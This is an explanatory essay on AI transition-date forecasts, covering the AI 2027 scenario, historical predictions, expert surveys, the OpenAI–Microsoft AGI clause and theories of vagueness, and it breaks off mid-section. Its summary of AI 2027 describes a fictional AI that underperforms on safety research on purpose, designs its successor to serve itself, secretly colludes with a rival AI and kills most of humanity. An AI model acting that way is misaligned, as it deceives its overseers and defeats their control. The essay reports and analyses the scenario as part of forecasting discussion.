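# Single-date forecasts of transformative AI and their use in utopian and catastrophic arguments

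## What a transition-date forecast says

A transition-date forecast is a prediction of the year in which artificial intelligence will cross some threshold, such as matching people at most kinds of work or surpassing them at all of it. Researchers have made such forecasts since at least the 1960s. People who expect AI to bring abundance and people who expect it to cause human extinction both rely on them, sometimes with the same few years in mind.

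*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes one such transition, in places month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Rodriguez and Cox, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President Vance.

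### The story and its two endings

The story begins in mid-2025 and follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its models help it improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of its best model (the file of numbers that makes up a trained system), which gives OpenBrain a rival only months behind. In March OpenBrain has a model that programs better than the best humans, and it runs 200,000 copies. By September a successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and its copies make a year of algorithmic progress every week.

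Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has given it different aims from the ones its makers wrote down. Staff notice several signs of this, one of which is that the model gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been underperforming on purpose. In October a whistleblower leaks the concerns to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the model.

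In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4, officials come to depend on it, and people probably lose their last real chance of control in December 2027. Robot factories spread. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, secretly make a deal under cover of a peace treaty, and in mid-2030 the system they designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

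In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and returns to a weaker model that reasons in readable English. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, but this time the American system is aligned. Poverty disappears and people begin to settle the solar system. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee of ten to twenty executives and officials that controls the AI will give up that power or keep it indefinitely.

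Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained why they added a second ending in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. They wanted to show what success might look like, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They had also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in a pause of two or three months, but struggled to find one that seemed realistic.

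### The four components

Apart from any narrative, a transition-date forecast has four parts: a threshold, a date, the statistic the date represents, and a claim about what follows.

The threshold is the event that the forecaster is dating. Kokotajlo and colleagues give dates for several, here as they fall in the race ending:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
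| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

In July, between the events in the first two rows, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI, so "2027" covers at least five events. They fit into one year only because *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will accelerate its own development. Someone who accepts the March date but doubts the acceleration could put the December event years later.

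Other forecasters use broader thresholds. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that do at least as well as people at most economically valuable work, in many different fields. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effect, which is to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. A system could therefore count as AGI in a laboratory some years before it became transformative.

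Readers can easily mistake an exact date for a confident forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to be concrete, knowing that this meant depicting one of many possible futures, and they do not claim to know that March 2027 is more likely than April. They compare the exercise to the US military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. Sarma and colleagues also use the comparison with military planning when they advise governments on AGI forecasts, because defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing how probable each one is.

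### The statistic behind the date

A single year is nearly always a summary of something wider. A forecaster who thinks carefully about AGI will give some probability to next year, some to the year after, and some to never. That whole spread of probability over possible dates is the forecaster's *timeline*. Here is an invented one, for a forecaster at the end of 2025:

| Year in which AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
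|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 13% | 36% |
| 2029 | 9% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 73% |
| 2036–2045 | 17% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | 100% |

The *mode* is the most likely single year, here 2027. (The row for 2031–2035 holds slightly more probability, but spread over five years.) The *median* is the date with half the probability before it. The running total passes 50% during 2030, so the median falls in that year. Likewise, the 10th *percentile* is the date with 10% of the probability before it, which falls in 2027, and the 90th percentile is the end of 2045. The span between those two dates is the *80% interval*.

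Without changing any beliefs, this forecaster could truthfully tell one journalist that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, another that there is an even chance of it by about 2030, and a third that it will very probably arrive by 2045. Although 2027 is the most likely year, the forecaster thinks there is a 77% chance that it will end without AGI.

*AI 2027* used 2027 as roughly the modal year for AGI. A footnote in the original explained that the scenario depicted "something like our mode" and that the team's median dates for AGI were somewhat later. Kokotajlo and colleagues specify that those medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, and in November 2025 they added a note to this effect to the foreword to prevent misunderstandings. Lifland told AXRP that when drafting began in early 2024, the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median. That median had moved later by publication,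 but the story kept its original timing, since shifting it all to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work.

The authors describe the pace of progress during 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats all humans at everything, as roughly their median guess, and they think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At five times slower, progress that starts in January 2027 would reach that final level around the end of 2031. The scenario thus combines a modal year with a median speed, which is reasonable for a story but makes it hard to say what statistic "December 2027" is.

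Some forecasters give a deadline, a date by which an event will have happened. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predicted AGI within five years. A deadline with a probability attached is a percentile, but without a probability it is hard to interpret. The foreword to the PDF edition of Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, which a reader could take to mean 20% or 60%.

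A year can also be a target. In *AI 2040*, the same team's sequel to *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the United States and China have agreed to hold it back. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as what the team thinks should happen, so it is a mistake to read 2040 as a revision of the 2027 forecast.

### The claim about what follows

The last component, the predicted impact, is the reason most people care about the date. Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the industrial revolution did, and they describe two endings in which the effects are very different.

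The two endings share every event up to the committee's vote, and their dates for superintelligence are only four months apart. Whether humanity goes extinct or settles the solar system depends on whether the company stops to fix its model and whether the fix works. The date and the consequences therefore need separate evidence. A reader could accept the forecast date and reject both endings, or find the race ending convincing but expect it to begin in 2045.

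### Earlier forecasts

Some early writers expected machines to overtake people but gave no year. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that "at some stage" we would have to expect the machines to take control.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made a bolder forecast in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby. People could educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine, after which science would advance explosively. He guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. He gave no range around that date, although he added that his expectations might be wrong and that machines might turn out to be merely very useful.

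In 1965 Good gave the process its lasting name, "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which would lead to the explosion. People remember the paper for this argument and tend to forget its forecast. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which puts his median before 2001. This forecast was more careful than "1978" because it included a rough probability, but it was still too early.

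*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes both of Good's passages and then forecasts when greater-than-human intelligence will arrive. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years in response to Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" is flawed because anyone can repeat it every year.

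In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no best guess within that range, the end of which is still ahead, and no probability that the event would fall outside it. He was also not quite consistent, since he wrote in the abstract that the technological means would exist "within thirty years", which would be 2023. His threshold was wider than AI, and computer networks, links between brains and computers, or improved human biology could also have met it. He allowed that the event might never happen if single neurons compute far more than most people believed.

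Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and later a director of engineering at Google, preferred to forecast single years. In a statement that appears in Press and Appearances' *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he predicts that an AI will pass a valid Turing test, and so reach human-level intelligence, in 2029. He predicts the "singularity", when people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, for 2045. The publisher's note to Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* traces the 2029 date to his books of 1999 and 2005, and he has kept both dates since.

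It is less clear that Kurzweil still predicts the same events. International Business Times, reporting on the later book, quotes him as expecting a millionfold expansion of intelligence by 2045, a thousand times smaller than his earlier figure for that year. He had tied 2045 to the point at which new hardware is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The research group AI Impacts had already found that threshold puzzling in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. It could not see why any particular event should happen then, and the advances he expected in the early 2030s already looked disruptive enough. It thought the number might make some sense as an upper bound.

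*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reports surveys that asked AI researchers and others for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answers across the combined sample were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Bostrom thought the experts had given too little probability to late arrival. Nobody could have made that objection to "1978", because a single date doesn't state how likely later dates are.

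Kokotajlo and his co-authors had distributions too, but their forecast still became famous under a single year. Readers have to ask whether that year refers to the coder in March, the superintelligence in December, or some later change in the world. They also have to ask why the promises and warnings depend on the date, if they do, and whether they would still hold after a delay of twenty years. And if a forecaster's real belief looks like the invented table above, how should they state it, given that most people will remember only one number?

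## How the date depends on the definition

A forecast year can refer to any of three kinds of event. AI reaches a *capability* threshold when some system can do a given task, whether or not anyone uses it for that. It reaches a *deployment* threshold when people use it for that task on a given scale, and an *effect* threshold when that use has changed society by a given amount. Sarma and colleagues draw the same distinction and think that different targets and definitions account for much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates.

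Most of the well-known milestones are capability thresholds:

| Milestone | What has to be true | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI | Capability |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability |
| Superintelligence | An AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability |
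| AGI, in OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | Capability |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability and cost |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability and cost |
| Majority of AI research automated | AI systems do more than half of AI research | Deployment |
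| Transformative AI | AI has changed the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did | Effect |

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments use the deployment threshold in the table as a trigger, so that planners who assumed a long wait would reconsider that assumption if AI systems came to do more than half of AI research.

Some of the names are misleading. "Full automation of labor" concerns only which machines could exist, though it sounds like the end of paid work. "Automated Coder" sounds like deployment because its definition involves a company choosing between staff and software. That choice is hypothetical, so an AI could meet the definition while every engineer kept their job.

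For any one ability, capability comes before deployment and deployment before effect. It doesn't follow that AGI has to come before a transformed society, because AI that falls short of a strict definition of AGI might still change a great deal. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters, seem to expect something like this. The panel's spring 2026 results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), include forecasts on a scale of social impact devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8 on this scale, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their median answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will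 have arrived by 2039. (The comparison is rough, since one figure is a mean and the other comes from multiplying two medians.)

### Two questions, 69 years apart

The best evidence that a question's wording changes the forecast date comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to set aside work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think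 feasibility, not adoption."

The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116. Earlier rounds of the survey had produced similar gaps:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Anyone who takes the definitions literally should, if anything, expect the opposite order, with FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Doing an occupation is itself a complicated task, or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The reverse need not hold, since some tasks may not belong to any occupation.

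No individual researcher had to contradict themselves to produce this result. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes them as separate groups. Grace and colleagues assigned topics at random, so the sceptics are also unlikely to have ended up in the FAOL group by chance.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they discuss several possibilities. It could be a pure framing effect, in which people give different dates for the same event because it is described differently. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. For example, someone might think a machine could do each of a surgeon's tasks but still not do a surgeon's job.

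The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group could allow for wars and other disasters. But this would explain most of a 69-year gap only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely. The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and date that too. They would naturally base their FAOL date on the hard case they had just pictured. The HLMI group had no such prompt, although "every task" covers the same hard cases. Because the two versions differ in several ways, the survey can't show which difference matters most.

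Another explanation, from Sarma and colleagues, is that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. This misreads the question, because Grace and colleagues explicitly told respondents to disregard adoption. But the explanation could still hold for some respondents, who may have estimated when the job would disappear despite the instruction, because the word "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and customers.

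Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, reaching human level would take a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But the 19-year figure is for a typical area of AI research, while HLMI and FAOL both depend on the slowest area.

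If the two questions do describe a single event, one could treat the answers as two measurements of the same belief. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) proposes combining them. The combined median would fall between 2047 and 2116, depending on how much weight each group received, and the FAOL group was less than half the size of the other.

None of these dates is a current estimate. The researchers answered in 2023, and they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the 2024 round of the survey, came out in September 2026 with a subtitle that includes the words "sooner than we thought", but its answers are now two years old too.

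### A definition with many clauses

One response to this problem is to define the threshold in more detail. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's panelists considered AGI using a definition with several conditions, each of which could delay the date in a different way.

The system must be commercially available. If a company built one that met every other condition but kept it for its own research, the date would not have arrived. Partial releases are harder to classify. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was limiting GPT-6 Astra to certain enterprise customers at its launch in September 2026, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as commercially available.

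The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better at the job than about nine in ten colleagues. This is a higher standard than outperforming the typical worker, though if AI is improving quickly, it may not take long to get from one to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute fixes the comparison at 2025 performance. Otherwise, the standard would keep rising as people became more productive by using AI.

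The system has to do this in every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors. This clause is the most likely to cause a long delay, because it makes the date depend on the slowest occupation. If AI passes the test in occupation *i* at time *Tᵢ*, then AGI arrives at max(*T₁*, …, *Tₙ*), however early most of those times are. Suppose there are 100 occupations and AI has a 99% chance of passing in each by 2040. If the occupations were independent, the chance of passing in all of them by then would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. They aren't independent, since whatever makes AI better at accounting probably helps with auditing too, so the real chance would be somewhere between 37% and 99%. A single occupation could still delay AGI, perhaps one where the important knowledge isn't written down, or where it takes years to find out whether somebody did the job well. OpenAI's charter avoids this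 because its definition covers only "most" economically valuable work.

Within each occupation, the system needs to win on only 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. This loosens the definition considerably, but how much depends on whether the 90% is measured by number of tasks, hours or value, which the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the question doesn't specify. A lawyer's court appearances might be 5% of the tasks on a list but a much larger share of what clients pay for.

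Finally, the system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that meets every other condition but costs 40 times as much as a person would qualify as AGI after three years if its cost halved every year. It would need a little over two more years to become cheaper than a person, as HLMI requires. Recent price changes suggest that this clause is unlikely to delay the date by decades on its own. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, Astra does better than its predecessor on software engineering at about 57% lower cost per completed task. Costs may not fall the same way in other occupations.

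LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so slow progress in robotics could delay HLMI, which covers every task, but not LEAP's AGI. Even so, LEAP's experts did not give an earlier date; their median, for worlds in which AGI arrives this century, is 2050. They were a different group from the HLMI respondents and answered two and a half years later, so the dates depend on more than the definition.

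The panelists were forecasting when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed, not when it would first exist. Agreement could come years late if nobody had tested AI against strong professionals in every occupation, or too early if panelists applied the conditions loosely. The Forecasting Research Institute adds a footnote that describes the event as AI beating "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This is a different event from the one in the main definition, because it requires more skill in a narrower range of occupations and has no cost limit.

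### Several milestones from the same forecasters

Surveys differ in both wording and respondents, which makes it hard to tell which of the two explains a difference in their dates, so it helps to look at individuals who date several milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029 and early 2032.

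In that update, "AGI" means TED-AI, which requires much more than an Automated Coder. An Automated Coder only has to be worth more to an AI company than its human engineers are. It could be poor at some parts of the job and qualify by being very fast at the rest, and it needn't know anything about medicine or law. TED-AI has to be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The time from TED-AI to superintelligence depends on how quickly AI improves after it matches the experts.

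Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, roughly as far as Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder. The interval between Kokotajlo's two medians therefore changed little, even though the evidence behind the update was mostly about coding. In their model, faster progress in coding also brings forward the later milestones.

The distance from coding to superintelligence is much less certain than either man's date for coding might suggest. If superintelligence followed a mid-2028 Automated Coder after nine months, as in *AI 2027*, it would arrive in spring 2029. At the slowest pace the team thought plausible, five times slower, it would arrive in spring 2032. (These dates are an illustration, not a forecast that Kokotajlo has made.)

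Kokotajlo revised his date partly because he changed his mind about what an Automated Coder must be able to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing how capable Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was, he lowered this to one year. He estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, so the lower requirement could account for around a third of the change in his date.

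Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same definition and model, but their dates for Automated Coder are two years apart. Sarma and colleagues found more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Who decides that the date has arrived

Someone has to judge whether a system meets the definition. In February 2026, a comment article in *Nature* argued that current AI already has human-level intelligence, and it drew replies. If the article is right, the date for that threshold has already passed. Its claim needn't conflict with LEAP's forecasts, made a few months later, because someone who takes "human-level" to mean the level of an ordinary person could accept it and still expect a long wait for a system that beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation.

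For some years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on the definition of AGI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The definition in OpenAI's charter was the obvious one to use, but a contract that depends on "most economically valuable work" is hard to enforce when nobody has specified how to measure it.

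Willison cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A profit figure is much easier to check than whether a system can do "most economically valuable work", but profit also depends on prices and competitors. A narrow product might meet this definition if it sold extremely well, and a system better than any human expert might not if rivals offered something similar for less.

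In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, until AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to dispute it, which is presumably why they wanted outsiders to judge.

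The same agreement had already begun to use calendar dates instead of AGI to set when rights end. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI came first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever was earlier.

With billions of dollars at stake, Microsoft and OpenAI had tried a definition, a profit test and a panel before their latest revision, in April 2026, set fixed dates instead. Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later supported that reading, telling reporters that the term no longer triggered anything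 in the contract. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks quoted by M.G. Siegler.

Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman, speaking at the model's launch, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Nobody at the launch had the job of deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Australian specialists disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

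It was not clear which definition of AGI Astra was supposed to meet. Fortune described OpenAI's definition as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans, whereas the company's charter requires only that systems outperform humans at *most* of it. A model could easily meet the charter's definition years before Fortune's version. The most relevant evidence would have been a result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, but TechRepublic noted that the company had left it out of the launch materials. Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but Fortune reported that by the time of the launch he thought it had come in bits and pieces.

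## Whether a vague threshold can have a date

If AGI comes piece by piece, as Brockman eventually concluded, it may not arrive in any particular year. People who object to transition dates for this reason may be thinking of any of four problems, some much easier to fix than others: several definitions, borderline cases under one definition, abilities that are uneven across tasks, or a change that people can recognise only in hindsight.

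### Four different problems

A term is *ambiguous* if it has several definitions, as "AGI" does. The writer Jasmine Sun has compiled more than 20 definitions of AGI and related concepts. Forecasters can deal with ambiguity by saying which definition they mean.

A term is *vague* if it has borderline cases even under a single definition. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI in 2002, defined it partly as AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as quoted in Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*. Anyone who adopts this definition still has to decide how much is reasonable, and they could not find that out by testing the system.

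In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine illustrates the difference between vagueness and ambiguity with made-up words that describe numbers. The only rules for one such word, "nice", are that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. The word is vague because these rules don't settle whether 13, 14 and 15 are nice. Another word is ambiguous because it has two complete rules, one applying it to every number above 15 and the other to every number above 14. A speaker can clear up confusion about whether this second word applies to 15 by saying which rule they mean. A speaker who calls 14 "nice" in the vague sense can't do the same, because no rule covers 14.

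Even when the cut-off for each task is exact, a definition of AGI needs a rule for combining results across tasks, because an AI may be far better than people at some and worse at others. One such rule is LEAP's requirement that AI pass in every non-physical occupation. Without a rule, it may be impossible to say which of two systems is closer to AGI. Similarly, if two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997).

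Finally, even when a definition is exact and has only one dimension, people may have to wait to learn whether it has been met. One well-known milestone is the world economy doubling in four years. If the first such period began in January 2031, nobody could be sure of it before the end of 2034. This is ordinary ignorance, which more data will remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reserves the term "absolute borderline case" for a question that no possible inquiry could settle, and only vagueness produces such cases.

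### The sorites argument for "transformative"

Philosophers have studied vagueness mainly through the sorites paradox, usually credited to Eubulides in the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. Here is a version for transformative AI:

1. On 1 January 2020, AI had not transformed the world.
2. If AI has not transformed the world by the end of one day, it has not done so by the end of the next.
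3. Therefore AI will not have transformed the world by 31 December 2100.

Suppose that by 2100 AI has in fact changed the world beyond all recognition. The conclusion is then false, but it follows from the premises in a little under 30,000 steps. The first premise is true. The second looks true as well, because one day's change is tiny compared with the industrial revolution. (It would look less plausible if the whole change could happen overnight.)

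In standard logic, the obvious response of rejecting the second premise implies that there are two consecutive days such that AI has not transformed the world by the end of the first but has by the end of the second. The second day would be the exact date of the transition. A solution to the paradox therefore has to include some answer to the question of when transformative AI arrived.

### An invented case

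Suppose a forecaster defines transformative AI as AI that does a substantial share of the paid work people did in 2025, measured in hours. The definition has one dimension and a fixed baseline, but "substantial" is vague. Suppose also that there are three reasonable ways to make it exact, which philosophers call admissible sharpenings, and that events go as follows:

| What "substantial" means | Year in which AI passes it |
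|---|---|
| At least 10% | 2026 |
| At least 20% | 2029 |
| At least 40% | 2034 |

A forecaster with perfect knowledge of events, including the hours of work that AI does in every occupation on every day until 2100, could fill in the right-hand column without error. The forecaster still couldn't say in which year transformative AI arrives, and more facts about AI or the economy would not help.

The eight-year spread depends on both the vagueness of the word and the pace of events. If AI went from 10% to 40% within 2029, all three sharpenings would give the same year, and the vagueness would hardly matter.

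Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists epistemicism, supervaluationism and degree theories among the most popular accounts of vagueness. On each account, the forecaster cannot say exactly when a vague threshold is crossed, but for a different reason.

**Epistemicism** holds that what people say with vague terms is true or false, but that in borderline cases they cannot know which. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, takes this position in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness* (Williamson, 1996). On this view, "substantial" might in fact mean at least 20%, in which case the transition happened in 2029.

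Williamson thinks that how people use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. He explains why people don't know where the boundary is with "margin for error" principles, which he defends in *Knowledge within the margin for error* (2007). If the boundary is at 20% and someone judges that 20.1% is substantial, they are right. But they would have judged the same of 19.9%, so they are right only by luck and don't know that 20.1% is substantial. People can know that a share is substantial only if it is some way past the boundary.

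Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Wright (1995), in *The epistemic conception of vagueness*, argues that epistemicists must explain both why anyone should believe that sharp cut-offs exist and why we can't find them. The margin for error helps explain why we can't find them, but it assumes that they exist. In *What makes it a heap?*, Williamson (1996) traces much of the resistance to his view to the idea that every truth is accessible from the truths in some suitable language. If he is right to reject this idea, even a forecaster with a complete record of hours worked can't work out from it the year in which the threshold for "substantial" was crossed.

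**Supervaluationism.** Fine argued in 1975 that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise (every "sharpening"), false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Transformative AI arrived in 2029" is true on one of the three sharpenings and false on the other two, so it is neither true nor false. "Transformative AI had arrived by the end of 2034" is true on all three, so it is true.

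Fine's theory also gives sensible results for combinations of sentences. "It first arrived in 2026" and "it first arrived in 2029" are both indefinite, but "it first arrived in 2026 and it first arrived in 2029" is false, because no sharpening makes both halves true. Oddly, "there was a year in which it arrived" is true, because every sharpening supplies a year, even though no sentence naming a particular year is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a real drawback of the theory, since people normally expect a claim that something exists to have an example that makes it true. Another difficulty is that "admissible" is vague too. If 10% is an admissible reading of "substantial", it is hard to see why 9.9% isn't.

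**Degree theories** hold that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. "AI has transformed the economy" becomes truer as AI does more of the work, with no sudden step from false to true. The sorites argument fails because each application of its second premise is slightly less than fully true. Under the logician Jan Łukasiewicz's rule, if *A* is true to degree *a* and *B* to a lower degree *b*, then "if *A*, then *B*" is true to degree 1 − *a* + *b*. Suppose the truth of "AI has not transformed the economy" falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 3,000 days. Each daily step is then true to degree 1 − 1/3,000, or about 0.9997. The error in one step is too small to notice, but 3,000 steps lead from a true statement to a false one.

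Degree theorists have to explain where the numbers come from. One possible source is that people draw the line in different places. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this with a threshold for "tall" that follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 185 cm is above the threshold about 84% of the time. One could measure the use of "transformative" in the same way, though the result would reflect how people use the word as much as what AI does.

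Combined claims cause more trouble. A common rule gives "*A* and *B*" the lower of their two degrees of truth. If "it first arrived in 2026" and "it first arrived in 2029" are both half true, then it is also half true that it first arrived in both years, which is absurd. Fine makes this objection with the example of a blob on the border between pink and red.

Philosophers have not settled which theory is right, but the three agree on the clear cases:

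| Statement about the invented case | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Degree theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had arrived by the end of 2025 | False | False | 0 |
| It arrived in 2029 | True or false, but nobody can know | Neither true nor false | Between 0 and 1 |
| It had arrived by the end of 2034 | True | True | 1 |

The forecaster can therefore say truthfully that transformative AI had not arrived by the end of 2025 and had by the end of 2034. More usefully, the forecaster can report that AI passed 10% in 2026, 20% in 2029 and 40% in 2034, which gives all the information that the word "transformative" could have conveyed. But the forecaster can't pick one of those three years and claim to have discovered that transformative AI arrived then.

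### Vagueness and probability

Real forecasters are also uncertain about events. Suppose that at the end of 2025, one gives a 90% chance that AI will pass 10% of hours by the end of 2030, a 60% chance that it will pass 20%, and a 15% chance that it will pass 40%. What is the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030?

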